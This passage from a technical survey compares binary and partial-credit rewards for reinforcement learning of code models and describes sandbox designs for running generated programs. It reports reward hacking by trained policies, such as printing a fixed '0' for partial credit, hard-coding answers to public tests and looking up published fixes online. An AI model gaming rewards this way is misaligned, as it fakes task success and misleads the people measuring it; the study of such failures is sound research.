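$$R_{\text{pass-rate}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

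A difficulty-weighted reward gives each test a weight $w_k$, usually larger for tests that few programs pass:

$$R_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A staged reward also pays for milestones that come before the first passed test. *CodeRL*'s four levels were an early example. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, use finer steps:

$$R_{\text{staged}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{the program does not parse} \\ 0.2 & \text{it parses} \\ 0.4 & \text{it also runs without an error} \\ 0.6 & \text{it also prints something} \\ 0.6 + 0.4\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_k s_k & \text{it passes some or all of the tests} \end{cases}$$

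### A group with no correct program

Suppose the task is to read a list of positive whole numbers and print, for each one, the product of all the others, modulo 12,345 (the remainder after division by 12,345). A fast program makes one pass from each end of the list, storing running products, and then combines them. A group of four rollouts contains no correct program:

- E multiplies all the numbers in full and divides the result by each number in turn. This works on short lists, but 100,000 nine-digit numbers have a product of about 900,000 digits, and the program runs out of time. It passes 80% of the tests.
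- F loops over the whole list again for every number. It is slower still and passes 60%.
- G uses the fast method but leaves out the last reduction modulo 12,345, so it is right only when the numbers are small. It passes 20%.
- H crashes and passes none.

The table shows the advantages that GRPO would compute. For the weighted reward, it assumes ten tests of increasing size, with the four largest counting three times as much as the others.

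| Program | Binary | Pass-rate | Weighted | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, brute force | 0 | +1.26 | +1.53 | +0.93 |
| F, slower brute force | 0 | +0.63 | +0.22 | +0.64 |
| G, right method with a small bug | 0 | −0.63 | −0.65 | +0.07 |
| H, crash | 0 | −1.26 | −1.09 | −1.65 |

The binary reward leaves the policy unchanged. The pass-rate reward makes both brute-force programs more likely and G, the nearly right program, less likely, although G needs only one small correction and E needs a new algorithm. E passes every test that G passes, so no choice of non-negative test weights can give G a higher reward than E. The staged reward moves G just above the average, but only because the crash lowers the average.

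Adding a correct program to the group doesn't remove the problem. Under the pass-rate reward, the correct program would get +1.29, but E would still get +0.75 and G −0.86. The binary reward would give the correct program +2 and the other four −0.5 each.

### The argument for partial credit

Trainers who favor partial credit usually argue that hard problems yield no full passes, that partial passes carry information, and that a program that passes more tests is nearer to a solution.

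There is good evidence that groups often contain no full pass. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on contest problems, allowing up to four attempts with test results after each. With a binary reward, typically 60% to 70% of groups were silent. With their partial-credit method, VeRPO, the share stayed below 25% for most of training. Some of this drop comes from groups in which every rollout succeeds. These groups are also silent under a binary reward, but VeRPO can distinguish their rollouts by the number of attempts they took.

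A group that gives no learning signal is not always a lasting obstacle, because the policy may learn from problems it can already solve and then begin to solve the harder ones. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues trained a policy that started at near-zero accuracy, and a binary reward was enough for it to begin learning.

Partial passes also separate programs that a binary reward treats alike. If all of a problem's tests tended to pass or fail together, pass rates would cluster at 0 and 1. Li and colleagues checked whether this happened during training with a pass-rate reward. Among groups whose rewards were not all the same, 77.5% had at least three different pass rates, and 47.2% of the programs had a rate strictly between 0 and 1. Calculating pass rates takes more computation because the trainer can no longer stop at the first failed test.

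The weak premise is that a program that passes more tests is closer to being correct. Programs E and G illustrate this weakness. Whether the premise holds in practice depends on how often real groups resemble the one in this example.

### A controlled comparison

Li and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each reward. The training set had 3,521 problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset, and the test set had 403 newer ones. Every run lasted 768 steps, each with 64 problems and 16 rollouts per problem, so each problem came up about 14 times. All other settings stayed the same.

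They repeated the comparison on the first model using REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which computes a program's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other programs in its group from the program's own reward. Unlike GRPO, RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass-rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
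| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

On the first model, the pass-rate reward led clearly in the early steps of GRPO training, but the binary reward caught up. The early lead was smaller with RLOO. By the end, the two rewards had nearly the same pass@1 in three of the four comparisons, and the binary reward was 2.2 points ahead in the fourth.

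The policies trained on binary rewards scored 1.7 to 2.3 points higher on pass@16 in all four comparisons. Four gaps in the same direction are more suggestive than one, but the comparisons use the same test problems, and Li and colleagues report one run per setting. In the first comparison, the binary-reward policy solved 15 problems that the other policy did not, and the other solved 8 that the binary-reward policy did not, a split that chance could easily produce.

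Partial credit did not lead to a new set of solved problems either. On the training set, the two policies from the first comparison agreed on 97% of the problems, with 2,650 solved by both and 774 by neither. If partial credit helped with problems that yield no full passes, the policy trained with it should have solved some of those 774.

Two variations on the first comparison did no better than the binary reward. One weighted the tests by difficulty, which Li and colleagues estimated from the pass rates of three models of different ability, and reached 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16. The other used the pass-rate reward for the first 256 steps and the binary reward for the rest. It reached 40.6% and 57.8%, almost exactly the binary result, so switching rewards avoided the loss on pass@16 in this run but brought no gain.

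### Whether updates move toward a correct program

To find out why a denser reward did not help, Li and colleagues examined single updates. They took an early version of the policy and chose problems for which its sixteen rollouts included no full pass. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, then wrote solutions until one passed every test, which worked for 392 problems. For each of these, they made one small update from the policy's own group and measured

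$$\Delta = \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y^*) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y^*)$$

where $\pi(y^*)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to the correct solution $y^*$. A positive Δ means that the update made the correct solution more likely.

With pass-rate rewards, Δ was close to zero for most problems. When Li and colleagues added a reworded copy of the correct solution to the group, Δ became clearly positive under either reward. They then measured Δ for individual rollouts in 20 randomly chosen groups. In many groups, some rollouts raised the probability of the correct solution and others lowered it, so their effects largely canceled out.

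The comparison with the reworded copy is easier to pass than it looks, because reinforcing a close copy of a program should make that program more likely. The probe also tracks the probability of a single text written by another model, and a policy could get closer to a correct solution of its own without making that text more likely. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a single step may miss effects that build up over many. Even a small positive effect would be an improvement on the binary reward, for which Δ is exactly zero in these groups. Such an effect may explain the pass-rate reward's early lead.

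Li and colleagues next asked what kinds of programs the reward favored. They had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct solution and name the cause of the failure. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to the correct solution and a small fix might repair it, and as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on guesswork that fitted the tests, or was too slow.

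Of the 392 problems, 318 had both helpful and harmful programs in the group. In 116 of these (36.5%), the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. In the rest, the best helpful program passed at least as many tests as the best harmful one.

In 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one, as with E and G. A single such pair is enough for a problem to count, and with sixteen rollouts one is likely even when most advantages have the right sign. For example, if a group had eight programs of each kind, each advantage had the right sign 70% of the time, and the errors were independent, 89% of such groups would contain at least one such pair.

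The 57.4% also depends on the judge and its instructions. The original instructions to DeepSeek-R1 included how many tests each program had passed. Without that information, the share fell to 41.9%, and with a stricter definition of harmful it fell to 21.7%. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, it was between 21.5% and 26.6%. The share of problems in which the best harmful program beat the best helpful one varied less, from 29% to 37% across all versions.

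The labels are based on the assumption that the policy must use the reference solution's algorithm to reach a correct program. A sound alternative algorithm with a small bug might be labelled harmful, and so would a brute-force program that the policy could later learn to speed up. The evidence therefore supports a moderate version of the objection, which is that the pass rate is an unreliable measure of how close a program is to being correct, though probably better than none.

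### Correcting for the number of easy tests

Wang and colleagues also found that the plain pass rate could do worse than a binary reward, but they attribute this to the mixture of easy and hard tests. On 53% of TACO problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy for Qwen3-8B before training, meaning that over 80% of its programs passed each one. The average reward in a group then depends mostly on these easy tests, and a program can beat the average by passing a few more of them while making no progress on the hard ones. They call this cardinality bias, because it comes from the number of easy tests.

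Their remedy, VeRPO, recomputes each test's weight for every group:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-\alpha \rho_k}}{\hat N(\rho_k) + \delta}$$

Here $\rho_k$ is the share of the group's attempts that pass test $k$. The numerator, with α set to 2, gives more weight to tests that few attempts pass. $\hat N(\rho_k)$ estimates how many tests have a similar pass rate, so a hundred equally easy tests together have roughly the weight of one. The small constant δ prevents division by zero.

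One of their examples has 100 easy tests, each passed by 95% of attempts, and 10 hard tests, each passed by 20%. Two programs both fail the full suite:

| Reward | Passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones | Passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of tests passed | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Sum of weights for difficulty only | 13.5 | 10.8 |
| Sum of VeRPO's weights | 0.14 | 0.41 |

Weighting by difficulty makes a hard test worth about 4.5 easy ones, but there are ten times as many easy tests, so the first program still scores higher. Only the last row puts the second program first. It is less clear that it should be first, because it fails half of the tests that almost every program passes, which could mean a serious fault.

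Heavy weights on rarely passed tests also make a faulty test more harmful. In another of their examples, one hard test has a weight of 0.67, while the 100 easy tests have a combined weight of about 0.15. If the hard test's expected output were wrong, a program that made the same mistake would earn more from that test than from all the easy tests together.

VeRPO keeps the full-pass verdict alongside partial credit. It computes one advantage for each attempt from the weighted tests and another from whether the rollout eventually passes every test, then adds the two. A success counts for slightly less with each attempt it takes.

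When the policy had one attempt in both training and evaluation, VeRPO scored 1.26 points higher than GRPO with a binary reward, averaged over six benchmark scores. With up to four attempts, the average gain was 3.12 points, and the largest was 8.83 points on Codeforces problems. The next table shows the effects of the method's separate parts in the four-attempt setting.

| Reward | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
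|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, standard GRPO | 91.23% | 30.50% | 31.61% |
| Pass rate only | 91.69% | 29.64% | 29.41% |
| Difficulty weights only | 91.46% | 30.28% | 35.23% |
| VeRPO's weights only | 92.31% | 31.14% | 37.62% |
| VeRPO's full-pass reward only | 91.58% | 30.64% | 34.68% |
| Full-pass reward and pass rate | 92.14% | 32.00% | 35.75% |
| Full-pass reward and difficulty weights | 91.31% | 30.57% | 35.11% |
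| Full VeRPO | 93.14% | 33.07% | 40.44% |

About 3 of the 8.83 points that VeRPO gained over standard GRPO on Codeforces came from its full-pass reward, not from partial credit. That reward alone scored 34.68%, compared with 31.61% for GRPO, presumably because it favors early successes or scales advantages differently. Adding the plain pass rate raised the score by 1.1 points. Using the corrected weights instead raised it by 5.8 points, which is the best evidence for partial credit in either study.

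Wang and colleagues give one figure for each setting and no measure of variation between runs. When they repeated the main comparison with Qwen3-4B, VeRPO again scored highest on every benchmark, by 3.5 points on average. But its gain was 6.3 points on LiveCodeBench and 2.9 on Codeforces, compared with 2.6 and 8.8 for the larger model. The size of the gain on any one benchmark is therefore uncertain, even if VeRPO does improve results overall.

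The VeRPO paper also tested AceCoder's 7-billion-parameter reward model as a source of denser feedback. With a single attempt, the model trained on this feedback scored 2.18 points below VeRPO on average. With several attempts, training collapsed after about 190 steps. Partial credit from real tests at least avoids the risk of a reward model causing such a collapse.

### Test groups and warm-up phases

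Some programming contests award points for subtasks, which are versions of the problem with smaller limits. By design, a brute-force program can earn the points for small inputs, but a contestant must solve all of a subtask to earn any points for it. *MiMo* (2025), a report on Xiaomi's 7-billion-parameter reasoning models, applies a similar idea to training. According to Li and colleagues, it groups a problem's tests by difficulty and divides the credit among subtasks. The final MiMo model outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on mathematics and code, but that result reflects the whole training program, and Li and colleagues note that the report evaluates the reward only briefly. They tried to approximate MiMo's reward with their own difficulty-weighted version, which did not help. Because they lacked the unpublished details, their result does not settle whether MiMo's version works.

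PRIME, a 2025 method for training a model to score the steps of an answer, uses the fraction of tests passed as its outcome reward for code, and CURE rewards its coder in much the same way. Li and colleagues point out that neither compares partial credit with a binary reward.

Partial credit is easier to justify when a policy cannot solve any problem of a certain kind. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) studies this case with DELTA, a benchmark of synthetic families of coding problems. On some families, the original model fails even after many attempts. A binary reward would then be zero for every group, and the model would have no easier successes within the family to build on. Training starts with a denser reward, which Li and colleagues identify as the pass rate, and then switches to the binary reward. After a long period with almost no reward, accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

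The jump cannot be attributed to partial credit alone, because the warm-up was combined with replaying earlier experience, ordering the problems by difficulty, and checking answers during generation. Still, the warm-up had less to contribute in Li and colleagues' own two-phase run, where the policy could eventually solve about three-quarters of the training problems with a binary reward.

### Paying for programs that merely run

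A reward for reaching an earlier milestone can be much easier to earn than one for passing tests. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write Lua, a less common language, and gave a reward of 1 to programs that passed every test and 0.2 to programs that finished without an error but printed the wrong output. During training, the average reward from partial credit rose faster than the average reward from full credit. Many of the answers they inspected were labeled a "draft" and made no attempt to solve the problem, for instance by printing only "0".

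| Reward | LiveCodeBench problems in Lua | Held-out Codeforces problems in Lua |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 23.00% | 24.76% |
| With 0.2 for running, first run | 18.57% | 13.33% |
| With 0.2 for running, second run | 20.16% | 15.62% |

The gap on LiveCodeBench is weak evidence. Two other runs with a binary reward and the same group size and temperature scored 19.87% and 21.58%, though perhaps on an earlier version of the training data. The drop on the held-out Codeforces problems is much larger and appeared in both runs. All of these policies still scored well above the untrained model's 11% on LiveCodeBench, so the partial reward reduced learning but did not stop it.

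A short calculation shows why the fixed string was attractive. Suppose a genuine attempt succeeds with probability p and crashes or runs out of time with probability e. Its average reward is p + 0.2(1 − p − e), while a program that prints "0" reliably earns 0.2. The genuine attempt pays better only if

$$p > \frac{e}{4}$$

If 60% of a policy's programs crash, it needs a success rate above 15% before attempting the problem earns more reward on average than settling for partial credit. A policy that is new to a programming language will often fall short of this, so the incentive to settle is strongest for the weak policies that partial credit is meant to help.

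The same researchers tried giving credit to programs that passed only the public tests in the problem statement, and policies learned to hard-code the answers. The researchers then settled on a binary reward. Their experiment is more relevant to rewards for running without errors than to the pass-rate reward, which gives no credit for a wrong output. But the pass-rate reward has a similar weakness on problems with few possible answers. If 70% of a problem's tests expect "NO", a program that always prints "NO" gets a reward of 0.7.

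Sijwali and Saha's staged reward gives more partial credit. It makes up 60% of the total score, and the other 40% is a security score from a tool that looks for risky code. A program that prints a fixed string and passes no tests earns 0.6 for function and 1 for security, or 0.76 overall, compared with 1 for a correct and secure program.

Their experiment is too small to show whether this reward helps or harms. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with PPO and tested each version on 20 problems. One version passed at least one test on one problem, and the others passed none. The share of programs with valid syntax rose from 45% before reinforcement learning to 60% in the version that passed a test, but fell to 15% and 25% in two others. The mean rewards they report are also lower than their formula allows for so many valid programs. They call the work a pilot study and list a comparison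 with a binary reward as future work.

### What could reconcile the results

The main studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found that the plain pass rate was usually no better than a binary reward. Weighting tests by difficulty did not help in Li and colleagues' experiments and had mixed results in Wang and colleagues'. The remaining disagreement is over VeRPO's correction for the number of easy tests, which Li and colleagues did not try. The correction produced a modest gain in the single-attempt setting, which is closest to the one Li and colleagues used.

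**Weak starting models.** Partial credit should matter most when full passes are rare. DELTA's results fit this, but Li and colleagues' fit only loosely. The pass-rate reward did worst with Qwen3-4B, their strongest model, but it did not help Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by far their weakest. Even that model ended with a pass@1 of 23%, so it was never a policy that always fails. The Lua experiment also shows that a weak starting model is more likely to learn to collect easy partial rewards.

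**Noisy tests.** If one test in a suite is wrong, a correct program gets 0 under a binary reward but nearly full marks under a pass-rate reward. Partial credit should therefore help more as the tests get worse. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this with RobustTests, whose graded reward added 0.55 points to the LiveCodeBench score. When they removed the input validator, the gain grew to 1.19 points. After inspecting tests by hand, they estimated that about 10% of those the validator accepts are still invalid.

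These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the explanation is also consistent with Li and colleagues' result. Most of their training set consisted of LeetCode problems with tests that the reference solutions passed, so there were fewer faulty tests for partial credit to compensate for. Zhang and colleagues' reward also gives brute-force programs little credit, because a program that fails even one test loses most of the reward. In a group where at least one program passes every test, the reward therefore behaves almost like a binary one.

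GRPO can turn a trivial difference in pass rates into a large advantage. Suppose three programs pass 25 of 50 tests and a fourth passes 26. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the fourth program gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same as if the fourth had passed every test and the others had failed them all. RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would give the fourth program +0.02, compared with +1 for a lone full pass under a binary reward.

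Li and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the faster early learning under GRPO. It could also make the later updates noisier. VeRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, and when Wang and colleagues added the division, its Codeforces score fell from 40.44% to 38.05%. But the pass-rate reward did not beat the binary reward under RLOO, which also omits it, so removing the division is not enough to make partial credit work. GRPO and RLOO both lack a critic, and Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to algorithms of that kind. Sijwali and Saha's PPO has a critic, but they did not run it with a binary reward, so we cannot tell from their experiment whether a critic makes a difference.

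## Sandboxes: isolation, reproducibility and throughput

A program written by a policy can accidentally damage the machine that runs it. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026), a report on DeepSeek's sandbox platform, describes an agent that ran `yes`, which prints the same line forever, and left tens of gigabytes of recorded output in storage. Another agent searched every file on the system for a piece of text, which triggered a bug that crashed the kernel, the core of the operating system.

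A sandbox has to contain accidents like these. It also has to enforce limits on time, memory and network access, and return the same verdict whenever it runs the same program. These requirements can conflict, because stronger isolation or a tighter limit can make a correct program fail.

### Four ways to isolate a program

The simplest sandbox is an ordinary process with time and memory limits. It starts almost immediately, but it shares the machine's files and kernel with other processes. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) has a similar design that reuses the host's kernel and skips most container setup. Its stored environments for the SWE-smith tasks take up 13.5 GB, compared with 295 GB for full container images.

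A container gives a program its own view of the files, the network and the running processes, and caps its use of processors and memory. The files come from an image, a package with all the software a task needs. But containers on the same machine share its kernel, so a program that crashes the kernel stops all of them.

gVisor, which Google released in 2018, adds a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program. When the sandboxed code asks to open a file or start a process, this second kernel handles the request, which leaves the code few ways to reach the real one. A small virtual machine, or microVM, goes further and boots a complete Linux kernel of its own.

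The next table combines measurements from several sources. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's sandbox service and compares it with three open-source systems. The Agent Sandbox project, one of the three, has published its own density tests. The developers of gVisor reported restore times in November 2026.

| Method | Kernel | Start-up | Sandboxes on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
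| Container | The host's | 1.45 to 2.46 s to create | 200 (Agent Sandbox), 3,200 (DeepSeek) |
| gVisor | A substitute that runs as a program | 0.07 to 0.94 s to restore a saved 2 GiB sandbox | 160 (Agent Sandbox) |
| MicroVM | Its own Linux kernel | 0.08 s to restore a saved 1 GiB sandbox | 800 (DeepSeek) |

The start-up times in the table can't be used to rank the methods, because restoring a saved sandbox takes less work than creating one. In the microVM system, 123 of 603 first commands also needed a retry. According to Huang and colleagues, microVMs start more slowly and use more memory than containers, so DeepSeek runs most repository tasks in containers and recommends microVMs for security-sensitive work.

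Start-up time matters less as tasks get longer. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) found that start-up times differed by up to 110-fold, with a hosted sandbox fastest and a full cloud virtual machine slowest. The gap shrank to about 1.9-fold once the task included copying a repository and running its tests. The researchers work for Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes, so their ranking needs independent confirmation.

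Cost also depends on where the sandboxes run. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, chose gVisor partly because it runs inside ordinary rented virtual machines, whereas they write that microVMs need physical machines. Yan and colleagues mention that microVMs can also run inside another virtual machine. Their own service uses ordinary containers, and they do not claim that it would stop malicious code in a neighboring container. DeepSeek runs its containers inside larger virtual machines so that a kernel crash affects only the containers in the same virtual machine.

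### Tencent's comparison of gVisor with Linux

A substitute kernel is suitable for computing rewards only if programs behave on it as they do on Linux. Tan and colleagues tested this at Tencent, which runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents. They ran 74,379 cases from ten datasets, mostly repository tasks, in both ordinary containers and gVisor. The pass rate was 86.78% in ordinary containers and 85.18% in gVisor, and fixes to gVisor raised its rate to 86.91%.

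The failures clustered in a few repositories, so one fix could repair hundreds of cases. For example, gVisor lacked a system call for copying part of a file, which made 16 subtests fail in the file-sharing program syncthing. Another bug made a terminal tool in each agent's container use 96.6% of a processor core when it should have been almost idle.

Other differences came from the tests. One test for Jekyll, a website generator, failed about a third of the time on any system, because it passed only if another test had already loaded a plugin it needed. Suppose such a test decides the reward for sixteen correct patches, and eleven pass. Those eleven each get an advantage of +0.67 and the other five each get −1.48, so the update favors some correct patches over others at random. Noise like this, which affects rollouts individually, did more harm in Plesner and colleagues' experiments than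 noise shared by a whole group.

Tan and colleagues conclude that replacing ordinary containers with gVisor barely reduces correctness, but gains and losses cancel in their totals. After the fixes, about 190 more cases passed under gVisor than under ordinary containers on four datasets, and about 90 fewer passed on three others. Since gVisor shouldn't turn a wrong result into a right one, many of the gains probably come from unstable tests. Counting the cases whose verdict changed in either direction would be more informative.

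They also report that about 13% of cases fail even in ordinary containers, largely because of unstable tests, faulty environments and flawed datasets. More than half of these failures come from one dataset, Multi-SWE-RL, where only 28% of cases passed because Tencent was still adapting its evaluation code. Without that dataset, the failure rate is 7%.

### How infrastructure changes rewards

A correct program can exceed its time limit just because the machine is busy. In Huang and colleagues' tests, other work on the same processor cores slowed time-sensitive tasks by 45.2%, or by 17.3% after they changed how the system schedules work. With a 2-second limit, a program that takes 1.5 seconds on an idle machine would fail after the first slowdown, at 2.18 seconds, and pass after the second, at 1.76 seconds. If all sixteen programs in a group are correct but four time out on an overloaded machine,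 those four get an advantage of −1.73 and the other twelve get +0.58.

A missing package usually makes every program in the group fail, which wastes the computation but does not push the policy in the wrong direction. An outage that starts partway through a group does more harm, because programs that ran earlier get the reward and equally good ones that ran later do not.

Blocking the network can have the same effect as a missing package. Yan and colleagues ran the reference patches for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified under several conditions, and the verdict varied for 15 of them. For 11 of those, it changed when the sandbox blocked outbound connections. But an open network lets an agent look up the published fix. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports that Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0% after it sealed the repositories' history and restricted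 internet access. *LEGO-RL* (2026) addresses both problems by restricting the network and packing everything the tests need into the image.

Reusing sandboxes during training saves start-up time but risks leftover state. If one program changes a settings file outside the repository, the next may pass or fail because of it. The usual Git commands for resetting a repository do not restore installed packages or stop background processes. Yan and colleagues therefore record the initial state of each sandbox, compare the sandbox with that record after every use, and delete it if they can't restore that state. On SWE-bench Verified, 8 of 64,199 checks (about 0.01%) required a fresh sandbox, compared with 23.7% on SWE-Gym. When they repeated 3,646 gradings from reused sandboxes, the verdict changed in four.

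Infrastructure can also cause false positives. An early version of Amazon's software could report a failed command as successful if the message containing the result arrived in two pieces. Yan and colleagues do not know how often this happened.

Before training, one system checks that each task's reference patch passes and that an empty patch fails under the exact settings of the training job. The empty patch passed on two SWE-bench Verified tasks, which were removed. During training, the system repeats a run if it detects an infrastructure failure, and gives a reward of 0 only if the tests fail or the patch cannot be applied. Timeouts are harder to classify because either a slow program or an overloaded machine can cause one. Rerunning the program on an idle machine could help distinguish the two, but would use extra compute.

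### Resource limits and coding scores

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures how much resource limits affect a benchmark score. The company ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with six levels of processor and memory limits. The strictest level killed a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount.

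| Limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strictest limit |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Increasing resources to three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes in attempts that would have failed anyway. Increasing them further reduced errors by another 1.6 points but raised success by almost 4, so the extra resources must also have helped the model solve more tasks. In one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of data-science libraries. Under tight limits, the container ran out of memory before they started writing the solution, although a program using only Python's standard library could have solved the task.

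In training, the same limit would reward the lean approach and penalize the heavy one. This may be desirable, but the trainer should choose it deliberately. The experiment tested finished models, so we don't know how large the effect would be on a policy during training.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Comparing two single runs would therefore probably miss a 1.54-point difference.

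A container has two memory settings, the amount the system reserves for it and the amount at which the system kills it. If they are equal, a brief peak in memory use can end a run. Anthropic recommends setting the second higher, and on Terminal-Bench, setting it three times as high removed most of the errors without a clear effect on scores. Yan and colleagues set the two equal, but average memory use in a sample of their sandboxes was 1.9% of the reserved amount. That leaves a lot of room, though peaks could be much higher than the average.

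### The load of one training step

A training step with 64 problems, 16 rollouts per problem and 100 tests per rollout requires 102,400 test runs. If each run takes 0.2 core-seconds (one core-second is one processor core working for one second), the total is 20,480 core-seconds, or 80 seconds on 256 fully used cores. Dynamic sampling increases the load because it discards groups whose rollouts all earn the same reward. If it discards half of the groups, the trainer has to test twice as many, which takes 160 seconds.

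The simplest way to divide the work is to give each core whole programs. With 1,024 programs, each core runs four, and each program takes 20 seconds. If one program exceeded a 10-second limit on each of its 100 tests, its core would need 1,000 seconds for that program alone, while most of the others would finish in 80. The total work would rise only to 21,460 core-seconds, so the step would take about 84 seconds if the system also divided the tests of a single program among cores.

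Stopping each program at its first failed test saves more time, and it doesn't affect a binary reward, which is 0 as soon as one test fails. If 80% of the programs are wrong and fail after five tests on average, the step needs 24,576 runs instead of 102,400 and takes about 19 seconds. The slow program would stop after its first timeout. A pass-rate reward needs the result of every test, so it still takes the full 80 seconds.

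Early stopping works less well when tests run in parallel, because a system that starts all the tests at once has none left to skip. A compromise is to run them in small batches, starting with the tests that most programs fail. Caching can reduce the load further, since a program in a compiled language needs compiling only once for all its tests, and identical programs can share a verdict if the tests are stable.

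### ScaleBox

*ScaleBox* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) combines parallel testing with automatic special judges. It is built on SandboxFusion, a 2024 sandbox that relies mainly on exact comparison.

In ScaleBox, a load balancer sends each answer to one of several machines. The machine extracts the code, checks whether the tests use text input, function calls or assertions, and prepares the tests to run. It tests several programs at once and runs each program's tests in parallel, with separate time limits for compilation, each test and the whole session. The checker first compares the output with the stored answer, allowing for differences in spacing and rounding, and runs a special judge only if the two do not match.

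A language model decides which problems need a judge and writes one for each. The system generates a new judge if the first rejects a known correct solution or accepts an output that is empty or known to be wrong. The check in CodeContests+ did not test whether judges accepted such outputs.

The model classified 14.57% of 34,757 Python problems as needing a special judge. Exact comparison rejected 59.01% of the correct solutions to those problems. Zheng and colleagues tested the judges on 27 difficult *AetherCode* problems with 269 correct and 260 wrong submissions. Judges written by DeepSeek-V3.2, the model they used for training, accepted 90.0% of the correct submissions and rejected 86.5% of the wrong ones. Judges written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, accepting 96.3% of the correct submissions and rejecting 88.5% of the wrong ones.

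The judges therefore remove many false negatives but add some false positives. DeepSeek-V3.2's judges have a Youden's J of 0.765. If exact comparison accepted 41% of correct solutions and no wrong ones, its J would be 0.41. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different problems. However, if only 5% of a policy's programs are correct, only 26% of the programs that such a judge accepts would be correct.

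Zheng and colleagues compared the throughput of ScaleBox with that of SandboxFusion and the built-in code execution in verl, a training framework. They ran the tests on 8,192 Python problems, using 64-core machines.

| System | Machines | Problems per second |
|---|---|---|
| SandboxFusion | 1 | 14.92 |
| verl | 1 | 24.73 |
| ScaleBox | 1 | 39.31 |
| ScaleBox | 2 | 50.13 |
| ScaleBox | 3 | 62.10 |

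On one machine, ScaleBox was 2.6 times as fast as SandboxFusion. The ScaleBox paper attributes the speedup to parallel tests and batch processing but does not measure their effects separately. Tripling the number of machines raised throughput by only 58%, which suggests that a shared bottleneck or a few slow problems limited the gain.

They then trained Qwen3-8B using GRPO with exact comparison alone or with judges added. The table shows pass@1 on two LiveCodeBench sets.

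| Training problems | Reward | Version 5 (279 problems) | Version 6 (170 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 25.09% | 27.21% |
| 1,200 | Exact comparison | 27.24% | 27.94% |
| 1,200 | With judges | 33.15% | 32.35% |
| 26,000 | Exact comparison | 37.19% | 34.12% |
| 26,000 | With judges | 38.17% | 36.03% |

Judges helped most with the 1,200 problems whose reference solutions failed exact comparison. But on the full set, where about a tenth of the problems needed a judge, the gain equals about three problems on each version. The two versions cover overlapping months, and Zheng and colleagues report only one result per setting. The experiment is good evidence that judges help on problems that exact comparison gets wrong, but weaker evidence that they help on an ordinary mixture of problems.

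### Running repository tasks at scale

Contest programs can share a few standard environments, but repository tasks need many different ones. In one week of early 2026, the files for DeepSeek's container and microVM environments took up more than 130 TB. The median container image served only three sandboxes within a job, so keeping copies of images on each machine saved little.

Programs used only about 4% to 13% of the data in the container images that Huang and colleagues sampled. DeepSeek therefore keeps images in shared storage and loads each part when a program first reads it. In a test with 8,192 containers on ten machines, the workload took about 35 minutes, as fast as when every image was already on the local disks. It took more than an hour when each machine had to download full images first. *LEGO-RL* and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describe loading images on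 demand.

Local copies are more useful when tasks repeat. Amazon's training runs used only 24 to 88 images each, and in one set of runs about 80% of repeat requests for an image came within ten seconds. On SWE-Gym tasks, creating a sandbox took a median of 4.1 seconds if the machine already had the image and 17.4 seconds if it did not. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) avoids the storage problem by using the same 1.1 GB image for every task and letting the model install anything else it needs, but failed installations become another source of unstable verdicts.

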